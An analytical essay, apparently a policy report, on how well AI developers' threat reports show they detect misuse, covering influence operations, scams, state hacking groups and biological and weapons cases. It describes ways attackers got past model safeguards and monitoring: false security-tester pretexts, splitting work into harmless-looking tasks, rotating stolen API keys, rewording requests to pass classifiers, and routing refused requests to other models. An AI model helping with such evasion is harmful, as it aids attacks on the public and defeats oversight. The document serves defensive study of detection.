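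The operators also claimed successes. They said that in May 2026 they had sent schools in Lima a fake email from the regional education authority, telling the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI did not accept the operators' claims at face value, because it also found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

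"Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day, used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the US-Iran conflict. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft emails to editors. They also used it for internal reports.

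Several operations with no known connection to each other used AI to help with their work reports. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, had ChatGPT edit reports that revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. Influence operators probably do this because they work for somebody and have to tell a manager or client what they did and what it achieved. These reports are very useful to investigators.

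These operators were less careful about what they told ChatGPT than about what they showed the public. Dark Clark's operators hid their nationality from their own employees but typed their personnel decisions into ChatGPT. The case is good evidence that OpenAI can recognise a sophisticated operation when the operators describe it to ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would find people who were as careful with ChatGPT as with the public.

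### The impact scale and the timing of discovery

OpenAI rated Dark Clark as Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, making it the first operation at that level that OpenAI has disrupted. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's messages spread beyond the accounts that first posted them. Ben Nimmo devised it in 2020, before he joined OpenAI, and the Brookings Institution published it.

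| Category | How far the messages spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no breakout | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| 2 | Several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The social media comments in "Bogus Bylines" |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | The articles in "Bogus Bylines"; "No Bell" (low end) |
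| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None so far |

The Polish politician's reaction to the Lima story may help explain Dark Clark's rating, though the press coverage does not give OpenAI's reasoning.

A high category doesn't necessarily mean that an operation persuaded many people. OpenAI put "No Bell" at the low end of Category 4 because African news sites had published some of its articles, although its largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. One post from a Russian content farm that OpenAI called "Fish Food" had more than 150,000 views, but the operation stayed in Category 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlets repeating its content. Ratings can also rest on operators' claims about themselves. OpenAI once put a returning Russian operation in Category 3 largely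 because of partnerships that later looked fictional.

Dark Clark had effects months before OpenAI exposed it. Johnson writes that in March 2026 fact-checkers examined a video claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that Bolivia's government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government issued a denial. OpenAI published its findings on 8 October, about seven months after the fact-check and five months after the fake recording. It may have banned the accounts earlier, but the press coverage doesn't give dates for the bans. The first article OpenAI found from the Iranian operation appeared in July 2025, and the latest appeared in October 2026, the month of the report.

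Both cases were therefore at least partly misses, because the operators had already got some of what they wanted. Late discovery is still useful against propaganda. Editors can drop a fake journalist, employees can find out who is paying them, and the operators have to build a new front. Dark Clark's success may even have made it easier to investigate, because the fact-checks and denials gave OpenAI public events to compare with the operators' reports. If an attack were meant to kill many people, the public event that confirmed an investigator's suspicions might be the attack itself.

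It is also hard to infer a trend from the rating. Dark Clark may be the first operation on ChatGPT to have this much impact, or only the first that OpenAI caught. Bot Mutiny counts 30 covert influence operations that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, but that count would miss an effective operation that produced its content and wrote its reports without ChatGPT.

### Two dating scams

Some scammers made almost no effort to hide from the developer. The people behind "Date Bait", very likely based in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. According to OpenAI, adverts led the men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers using ChatGPT later took over and pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions", calling the last and largest payment "the kill".

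They also used ChatGPT for office work. It produced daily reports listing each victim with an estimated "kill" value, and translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. A few workers told ChatGPT that their occupation was "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. Even if OpenAI found it some other way, anybody who read these conversations would have known it was a scam.

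The "False Witness" operation targeted people who had already lost money to scammers. Its operators posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime unit, and used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards. The FBI and at least one law firm they impersonated issued public warnings about the scam. OpenAI cites the warnings but does not say whether they led it to the accounts.

Anthropic faced a harder problem with GTG-15001, the dating-app network in its September report. Although the network ran more than 4,700 AI personas, reached at least 25,000 people and sent about two messages every second, no single exchange revealed the deception.

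Evidence from outside the individual exchanges must therefore have revealed the fraud. It may have been the number of personas one operator controlled, how the apps were advertised, or a complaint from a user. These are guesses, but each kind of evidence depends on the network's size or its contact with the public. Misuse can be easy to recognise when users describe it, as in Date Bait, but GTG-15001 shows that a developer can sometimes recognise it without such a description if there is enough other activity to examine.

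### Which clues a quiet planner would leave

Someone planning mass harm alone, with a new account and a few short sessions, would leave few of these clues. The developer would see no unusual volume of activity and no link to a previously banned account. It would also see no access from a barred country if the person lived somewhere the service is offered. Use of a VPN would reveal little, since many harmless people use one.

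Tips would also be less likely to come from the same sources. Propaganda and scams only work if strangers see them, so social media companies, journalists and victims see them too. In the Fish Food case, a user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. A person working towards a biological attack has no reason to publish anything. A relative, a supplier of laboratory equipment or the police might still notice something, but these cases don't show how often they would contact an AI company.

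It is harder to judge whether the planner's own words would give them away. A lone attacker has no manager to report to, so status reports, the most common clue in the influence cases, would probably be missing. But the scammers' tax questions show that people sometimes tell a chatbot incriminating things for no good reason, and a careless planner might do the same. The influence cases are more relevant to attempts at mass harm that are organised like an office. A state weapons programme, for example, has budgets, supervisors and progress reports, and its staff might well ask a chatbot to edit the reports.

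Of the eight cases, "Silver Lining Playbook" is the closest to quiet misuse and the best evidence of a working defence. OpenAI banned a small set of accounts, probably Chinese, used to draft emails inviting US officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting. The requests were not technically sophisticated, and some looked like ordinary recruitment. OpenAI suspected the operators were trying to recruit sources for a foreign intelligence service. It saw no evidence that any target had replied, so it may have acted before the operators got what they wanted.

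The operators still left more traces than someone who used the model only briefly would. They were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, a pattern that shows only with repeated use. They also claimed to work for a Hong Kong company but wrote in the simplified characters typical of the mainland. The company had a website and LinkedIn profiles that investigators could examine. A student who asks a few questions about a virus under a false pretext might leave nothing similar to check.

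Of the methods used to detect nuisance-level misuse, automated filters are the most likely to help against mass harm too, and they might even work better there. A post criticising Ukraine looks like many sincere political posts, so its content does little to identify who wrote it. Far fewer people ask how to make a virus spread more easily, and a filter could flag that question the first time somebody asked it. The influence and scam cases provide no evidence of how reliably filters do this, because OpenAI does not credit a filter with finding any of them.

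## What the reports show about skilled hackers

Professional hackers are a harder test of a developer's defences than propagandists or scammers, because hiding is part of their job. The reports describe several government spies, including a group linked to one of Russia's best-known espionage operations, which suggests that developers catch more than careless amateurs. But most of these hackers had already stolen something before they lost their accounts, and the reports seldom explain how the developers detected them.

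### A state group that posed as security testers

The best-documented case is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The group, GTG-1002, attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

The hackers built their system around Claude Code, a programming tool that can write and run commands. After a person chose the target, the system split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms testing clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for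 one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

The cover story worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human could type. Anthropic doesn't say whether an automated alert or an analyst noticed the activity.

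By then the group had taken data from at least one technology company and had apparently passed its access to other teams, who could go on spying without Claude. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so readers can't work out how long detection took. Claude's unreliability partly held the hackers back. It sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

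This is strong evidence that developers catch some skilled hackers, not only amateurs. It is weaker evidence of a high detection rate, because GTG-1002 achieved some of its aims before it was caught.

### Russian spies with self-repairing malware

The second state group, GTG-20006, worked harder to hide from its victims. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies.

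The group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware. If any did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until none detected it. Defenders normally slow spies down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the spies to build new ones. Automating the rebuilding makes it much less work for the spies.

Before Anthropic stopped them, the hackers took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and compromised at least three companies that run hotel WiFi to offer malware to guests who connected.

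Anthropic doesn't say how long the activity lasted or how it discovered the group. It mentions that Microsoft published a report on the hotel technique in July 2026, but not whether that report led it to the accounts. The case shows that Anthropic can find elite spies, but not that it found them early or without help.

It is also unclear how hard the group tried to hide from Anthropic. The report describes at length how the group deceived its victims, for example by suppressing read receipts while copying WhatsApp conversations, but says much less about how it disguised its use of Claude. The group relied on Claude at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

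### Criminals who used other people's accounts

Some criminals did hide from the developer. ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic banned several clusters of accounts that it suspects belonged to affiliates. One affiliate used Claude while attacking a company that supplies software to other businesses, and took data from thousands of its customers. Another took data from roughly 200 customers of a software provider. In one breach, bulk theft began only a few hours after the first access.

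The affiliates were careless in some ways. One exposed the internet address of his own server and the credentials for several of his messaging bots. But they also stole API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. One used a victim's key to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. A stolen key also helps hide the attacker, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

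A French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, spent a month in spring 2026 attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist rotated between the keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic, got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and built a dark-web service for looking up people affiliated with a political movement.

The activist may be the most careful person in Anthropic's cyber cases, if "careful" means good at hiding from the developer. Anthropic caught this person anyway, which counts in favour of its defences, but how much depends on what led to the discovery. For example, a customer could have reported an unexpected bill, and a planner using their own account would not prompt such a report.

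### What gave the hackers away

Anthropic's August 2025 report gives more detail than the two later reports about how misuse was discovered. The table combines three cases from the August report with those from the later two.

| Actor | What it achieved before losing access | How long it ran | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese group attacking Vietnam | Apparently compromised telecoms providers and government databases | Nine months | Ad hoc threat hunting |
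| GTG-1002 (China) | A handful of break-ins | Start not stated; investigation took ten days | Sustained activity |
| GTG-20006 (Russia) | Email from at least eight organisations | Not stated | Not stated |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Data from thousands of organisations | Not stated, but about three weeks on one stolen key | Not stated |
| GTG-50029 (activist) | Access to at least 14 organisations | A month on stolen keys | Not stated |
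| Russian-speaking malware developer | Working malware, probably in use | Not stated | Automated analysis of conversations |
| North Korean malware group | Nothing on Claude | Stopped before its first prompt | Automated risk detection |

Threat hunting means looking for misuse without waiting for an alert. Anthropic's analysts found a sophisticated Chinese group this way, but its campaign against Vietnam had lasted nine months. The company's routine detection presumably missed the group for much of that time, since Anthropic afterwards built new systems to detect similar activity.

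The North Korean case is the most complete success. The group opened four accounts on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's automated system immediately banned two, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. None of the accounts had been used, so heavy use can't explain the bans. But the group had connected through internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. A person with no criminal history wouldn't appear in such reports.

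Anthropic found the malware developer with Clio, a tool that analyses large numbers of conversations while protecting users' privacy. This is encouraging because Clio can find misuse without a tip or a known address. But samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Even if Anthropic had found the developer the next day, the malware might already have been in use.

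Developers therefore catch some skilled hackers as well as careless amateurs, but the skilled hackers they catch usually either use the model heavily or have a history that other investigators know about. Google's cases are similar. In May 2026 it described a North Korean group, APT45, that had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. This pattern may partly reflect which cases developers choose to publish, since a hacker who asked only a few questions would make a less interesting case study even if the developer had caught them.

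### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covers many more hackers than the case studies do. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summary. They matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, from early research on a target to the final damage. This produced 13,873 recorded actions covering 482 techniques.

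They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. If these were multiplied, someone who had written working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives such a person a score above zero, but it also means that a high score doesn't show that an attack worked.

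Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. The most common use was writing malware, which 560 of the 832 accounts did. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a hacked network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. They had presumably already broken into a network, so the bans came too late to prevent those break-ins.

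An actor's technical skill was a poor predictor of how dangerous they were. The correlation between skill and the rest of the actor's risk score was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Catching amateurs is therefore more useful than it might seem, because an amateur with a capable model can now do things that used to require a professional.

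The rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts at medium risk or above is harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues think hackers are moving towards riskier activities. They cite the use of AI to find accounts inside hacked networks, which rose by 8.9%, and its use for phishing, which fell by 8.6%. They may be right, but the study can't establish a trend for all attackers.

One reason is that the study includes only accounts with detailed records. Suppose that in the first half of the year, 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones had such records, so 33% were riskier. If filters then banned minor offenders so quickly that only 80 low-risk accounts left detailed records, the riskier share would rise to 56% even if the number of riskier accounts stayed at 100. These invented counts show how better detection could produce the same rise.

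The sample also excludes everybody Anthropic missed and everybody who used another company's model. Hackers who moved between models during the year could have changed the mix of hackers on Claude without changing the mix overall. Because the score includes the model's contribution, the same person could also score higher by using a better model. That would be a real increase in danger, but it wouldn't mean that more dangerous people were trying.

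The study would reveal more about Anthropic's defences if it separated the accounts by how the company found them. Guru and colleagues say only that automated safeguards and human investigations both contributed.

### From faster work to new exploits

In October 2025 OpenAI concluded that hackers were using its models to speed up familiar methods and had not gained novel capabilities from them. Google's reports suggest that this stopped being true within about a year. If it were still true, a hacker whom developers failed to detect would be only somewhat more dangerous than one without AI.

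Hackers' use of AI changed gradually. On 5 November 2025 Google reported that hackers had begun to deploy malware that could alter its own behaviour by using AI while it ran. Google's February 2026 update still described hackers' gains from AI in late 2025 mainly as higher productivity in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's vendor. This one got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and invented severity score.

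Criminal groups had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google told the vendor, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. This didn't require banning an account. Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, and doesn't name the model they did use. The developer of a commercial model may have missed them, or they may have used an open-weight model on their own computers, where no developer could have seen them.

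Google's next tracker, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, published on 8 September 2026, described a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses without waiting for instructions. But CyberInsider reported that Google had not yet seen anyone run a system that found and exploited zero-days against real targets without human involvement.

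On 16 November Google followed that tracker with *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which describes what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack run from start to finish by AI. The system, which they call exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update to work out which flaw the update repaired. It then writes an exploit and launches it against sites that haven't updated yet. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the victims' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. These flaws were already public, so exploit_agent isn't quite the automated system for finding zero-days that Google had been unable to find in September.

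Other hackers, though, were using AI to look for unknown flaws. Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking espionage group, GTG-10007, that had Claude examine the software of network equipment around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. Two of the operators were undergraduates. OpenAI's conclusion still holds in one sense, because Anthropic says none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new type of attack. But people can now carry out familiar attacks that they couldn't have managed before.

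The new systems are not necessarily harder to catch. Google found exploit_agent on a server that the tool's operators had left exposed, and found a separate platform with more than 23,800 stolen credentials the same way. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's view that such tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders. Google expects them to become stealthier as they improve. For now, their discovery may again be due more to the hackers' carelessness than to the strength of the defence.

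Fast attacks are harder to detect early. Anthropic took ten days to map GTG-1002's operation, and a six-hour attack would be over long before such an investigation finished. An automated filter might still stop the attack if it recognised the activity in time.

The exploit_agent case could also provide an independent test, which bans can't. The system was connected to several commercial models as well as local ones, so the commercial suppliers could check whether they had already flagged the accounts. Neither Otto nor Markovic mentions such a check.

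In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, says he thinks it is now safe to assume that every threat actor uses AI in some way. If he is right, the few dozen groups in the developers' reports are a small part of the total. Some of the others are out of developers' reach, such as a China-linked group, also described by ITPro, that attacked American medical facilities and ran its own model on cloud systems it had broken into.

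Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which is encouraging but ambiguous. Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. These may have turned hackers away, or some hackers may have used the models without Anthropic noticing.

### What carries over to graver threats

The best argument for treating these cases as evidence about mass harm is that routine investigations build abilities a company would need in an emergency. A team will find few or no real attempts at mass killing to practise on, but it can practise on hackers every week. At Anthropic, one threat-intelligence team reports on hacking, fraud, propaganda, biological misuse and weapons, so the people who trace spies can apply what they learn to somebody building a weapon.

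Developers' detection tools improve with each case. After investigating North Koreans who used Claude to hold remote jobs under false identities, Anthropic improved its system for comparing activity on its service with known suspicious addresses and other indicators. After a case involving a ransomware seller, it added ways to detect malware that users upload or generate. The malware detector won't catch a dangerous biology question, but the comparison system works whatever the user asks about.

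Some of the experience with hackers applies even more directly to biological misuse. Anthropic learned from hacking cases how criminals steal and resell access to Claude, and one of its biological cases also came through a reseller. GTG-1002 split its attack into tasks that looked harmless, and someone planning a biological attack could similarly split the work into ordinary scientific questions. Methods that link the parts of a hacking operation might therefore also work on a biological one. In response to GTG-1002, Anthropic said it was developing early detection for autonomous cyberattacks and new techniques for investigating large, distributed operations.

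Partnerships also matter, because an official who has received several accurate warnings about hackers from a company would probably act faster on its warning about a biological attack than an official who had never heard from it.

This argument is convincing about what happens once a team has a lead to investigate, but less so about how the team gets one. Hackers leave evidence outside the developer's service, such as malware samples, complaints from angry victims and reports by security firms. This evidence exposes some hackers, and the developer can also use it to learn which of its suspicions were correct and improve its filters. A team looking for people planning mass harm has very few confirmed cases to learn from.

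Timing is the other difficulty. Finding a spy after a theft is still a success for the defence, because victims can change their passwords and remove the intruder, and other organisations can look for the same tools. If a developer discovered a plan for mass killing only after the attacker had succeeded, people would already be dead.

The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, however. A hacker can use Claude's answer within minutes, whereas somebody making a biological weapon would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which could take months. A response that took several weeks would fail against GTG-1002, but might still come in time to prevent a biological attack. But a ban doesn't remove the answers the person already has, so somebody would also have to find and stop that person in the real world.

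## The biological and weapons cases

The published cases closest to an attempt at mass harm are in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Five involve scientists who used Claude for work on dangerous viruses or toxins, and six involve people developing, studying or buying military equipment. Many of these people had professional skills and links to a government, so catching them is more impressive than catching a scammer. But Anthropic never found out what the scientists' work was ultimately for, and its filters let much of that work through.

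The main difficulty is that so much biology is dual use. Several countries have pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, for example, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. A company that sees a scientist studying a toxin can't tell from the subject alone whether the scientist has a weapon or a treatment in mind.

### Five research projects

| Field of work | Claude model | What the classifier blocked | What Claude provided | Stated reason for the ban |
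|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function research on chikungunya virus | Not stated | Every exchange about a grant application | Later, editing of research write-ups | Not stated |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Nothing reported on these models | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing | Not stated |
| How orthopoxviruses evade the immune system | Opus 5 | Nothing | A complete grant application | Not stated |
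| Venom toxins as a source of medicines | Not stated | Little | Help with a catalogue of toxins and software for designing new ones | Use from a barred region |
| Redesign of toxins | Not stated | Little | Help with the research and its progress reports | Use from a barred region |

Gain-of-function research alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property. Scientists do it to learn which natural changes would make a virus more dangerous, but in the process they may create a more dangerous virus.

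### The chikungunya application

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every other exchange about it. The applicants wanted to study how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain, might spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's staff still looked further because the application seemed to come from civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute.

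They found a platform that provided AI models to dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through servers in the United States and used a service with zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep the content of a customer's requests.

This case is the best evidence of a working defence among the five biological cases. A routine filter flagged the request before Claude had helped with the application, and the investigation then identified many other users.

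Luck may have played a part. Anthropic writes that the request would normally have gone through the platform, which suggests that this one did not. If it had, the filter might still have blocked it, but investigators might have had no text to read.

The block also held back the research less than it first appears. The platform's developer had built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered the requests. The platform's operator soon returned after the bans, and Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models. The operator had presented the job to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

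Anthropic had refused to help with the grant application for the chikungunya research, but Claude later edited write-ups of the work. These described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, whereas the application had been about a gain. The new wording may have got past the filter, or the filter may not have covered this kind of editing. Anthropic infers from the write-ups that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It had therefore unknowingly helped people present their results.

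### Bird flu on the weakest models

The bird flu researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. Bird flu does not yet spread efficiently between people, but roughly half of confirmed human cases have been fatal, so a version that did spread efficiently would be extremely dangerous. Anthropic says the plan was at a very early stage, but labels in the data suggested the group probably had the virus in its laboratory.

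The researcher connected through a rented server in the United States and signed up with an anonymous email address. All conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model would have given.

Anthropic credits its classifiers for this, because they block such work on its stronger models. If that is right, a filter can reduce the harm a person does even when nobody has noticed them. But Anthropic doesn't report that the researcher tried a stronger model and was refused. The researcher might have chosen a cheaper model or had access to nothing else.

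This kind of protection also weakens over time. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, a newer model. As companies replace old models, the weakest available model gets better, and at some point it may be good enough to help an expert. Anthropic would have to extend its strict filters to the weak models before then.

Anthropic found the researcher after several weeks and thousands of messages, and does not explain how it did so. That is late for stopping someone from getting answers from a model. But the experiments were mostly still plans, so a government warned at this stage would have had time to intervene before the laboratory made something dangerous, provided it had any influence over the laboratory.

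### Work the filters let through

In both the orthopoxvirus and chikungunya cases, the user wanted a grant application for virus research at a state-linked laboratory. Claude refused to help with the chikungunya application, but Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application, including the central hypothesis, the design of the experiments and the plans for what to do if they failed. Opus 5 is a much stronger model than the one the bird flu researcher had used.

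Anthropic says the main difference was the stated aim. The orthopoxvirus application was explicitly about weakening a virus, so the classifier did not block it. Anthropic acknowledges that knowing which genes protect a virus from the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to strengthen it. The classifier therefore responded to the applicants' description of their purpose, which applicants can word as they choose.

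To get from a grant application to a weapon, the laboratory would still need the money and then months or years of work with live viruses in secure facilities. Claude probably saved an expert some days of writing. The implications for detection are more worrying, because the user got everything they asked for in about an hour. Anthropic traced the account's logins to servers it already associated with a banned group of fake accounts, and doesn't mention any alert triggered by the biological content.

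The filter let the work through in the two toxin cases because Anthropic built it to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons with catastrophic potential. These users were experts studying new compounds, mostly for medical purposes. One wanted to develop painkillers and antidepressants from venom, although some of the molecules in the catalogue could cause paralysis. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in the quarterly progress reports vague.

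The filter did what Anthropic intended in these cases, so they should not be counted as failures, but they show how narrow its task was. A high score on blocking known weapons would not measure how well Anthropic can recognise an expert who is making something new.

Anthropic could block far more biology, as it already does on Claude Fable 5. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) complained in July that Fable 5 would not do anything remotely related to biology, including interpreting some laboratory data. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the beneficial work while preventing the harmful work in such technical areas, and that the company should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has checked.

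### Bans that did not depend on intent

Anthropic closed the two toxin accounts because their users were in regions where it does not offer Claude. It gives no specific reason for the bans in the other three cases, but says that people in all five cases had got around its regional restrictions. Anthropic could therefore have banned all of these users without deciding whether they were dangerous.

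This helps the company, which doesn't have to prove anything about a scientist's motives. The five bans are legitimate and may even have prevented harm, but they don't show that the company correctly identified five threats.

In a region where Claude is barred, everyone who uses it has to get around the restriction, whether they are developing a weapon or a vaccine. A false location therefore doesn't help investigators tell which of these users have bad intent.

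Other kinds of concealment could be more informative than a disguised location. The toxin researcher's vague progress reports are odder, since scientists usually want their funders to know what they have achieved. The vagueness might still have an ordinary explanation, such as fear that a rival would learn about unpublished work.

Anthropic's 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions gives a rough idea of how much harmless research surrounds such cases. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary science. Anthropic wrote that some had notable dual-use potential but, as Gounder notes, did not say how many.

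Press coverage was less cautious. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported about 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity". Anthropic had described most of the 35 as ordinary science, but readers of the story could easily conclude that the company finds more than one suspicious biology project a day.

To Anthropic's credit, the sweep shows that the company can find state-linked scientists without waiting for a filter to block something. It also illustrates the problem of false positives. Suppose that one of the 35 projects belonged to a weapons programme. Banning everyone in the sweep would stop that project and 34 harmless ones, while banning only those whose conversations revealed a harmful purpose might not stop it.

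### What outside experts made of the cases

Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, reviewed Anthropic's report before its release and told The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. His description goes well beyond Anthropic's own position. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the same newspaper that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

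Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more cautious. He told Gounder that the published details do not show whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme, and that it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret one. He said all the viruses and toxins involved are current public health threats somewhere in the world. A military institute might study them to protect its own troops, as the US military does.

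Koblentz accepts that evasion can indicate a weapons programme, because such programmes try to stay secret. But he thinks scientists may simply want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, whom Gounder quotes anonymously, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in America and Europe.

Gain-of-function research is not in itself a sign of bad intent. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) quotes a scientist who said that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the kind that causes most concern. A handful of these were in the United States, where the National Institutes of Health historically paid for the work. An August issue of *Five Things* (2026) reported that the US health department had formally banned what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research that summer. A foreign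 scientist who proposes such work today may therefore be proposing what American scientists once did with public money.

Koblentz's reading fits the public evidence better than Weber's. To judge whether a project belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of the funding and other signs that the country has an active programme. Anthropic may know some of these things, but it withheld the names that would let anybody else check. It says it shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities. Intelligence agencies probably know more than the company does, so sharing the findings may be more useful than any judgement Anthropic could make from the conversations alone.

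But Weber's policy does not depend on his being right about these five cases. He believes that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons, and wants to deny their researchers access to the most capable models. If a few scientists in a country work on weapons and nobody can tell which ones, denying access to all of them would slow down the few. It would also deprive many others of a tool for developing vaccines and treatments. People who agree about what Anthropic found may still disagree about the policy, because they differ over how likely a weapons programme is and how much the lost research matters.

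For now, the companies make that choice. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that firms are making value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". In a post that Gounder quotes, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised Anthropic for discovering and disclosing the cases. But he stressed that its efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires anyone to assess the most advanced models for such risks.

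### Rockets and purchase orders

The users' purpose is clearer in the weapons cases. The cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Anthropic did not name the group, but The New York Times says the context makes clear that it was the Iran-backed Houthi militia.

The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several instances of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. They hid what the software was for and split the work between sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

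The cell then fired a rocket in a test that apparently failed. Within hours, its members were asking Claude to help them find out why, so Anthropic had not cut off their access before they tested a weapon. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

The failed test matters for the argument about mass harm because people building weapons rarely succeed at the first attempt. Each failure gives them a reason to ask for help again, and a question about what went wrong can reveal more than the original request. A biological weapons developer might also need help understanding a failure, but that misuse would be harder to recognise. Any biologist would ask about a failed experiment, whereas few people outside the military need to know why a guided missile missed its target.

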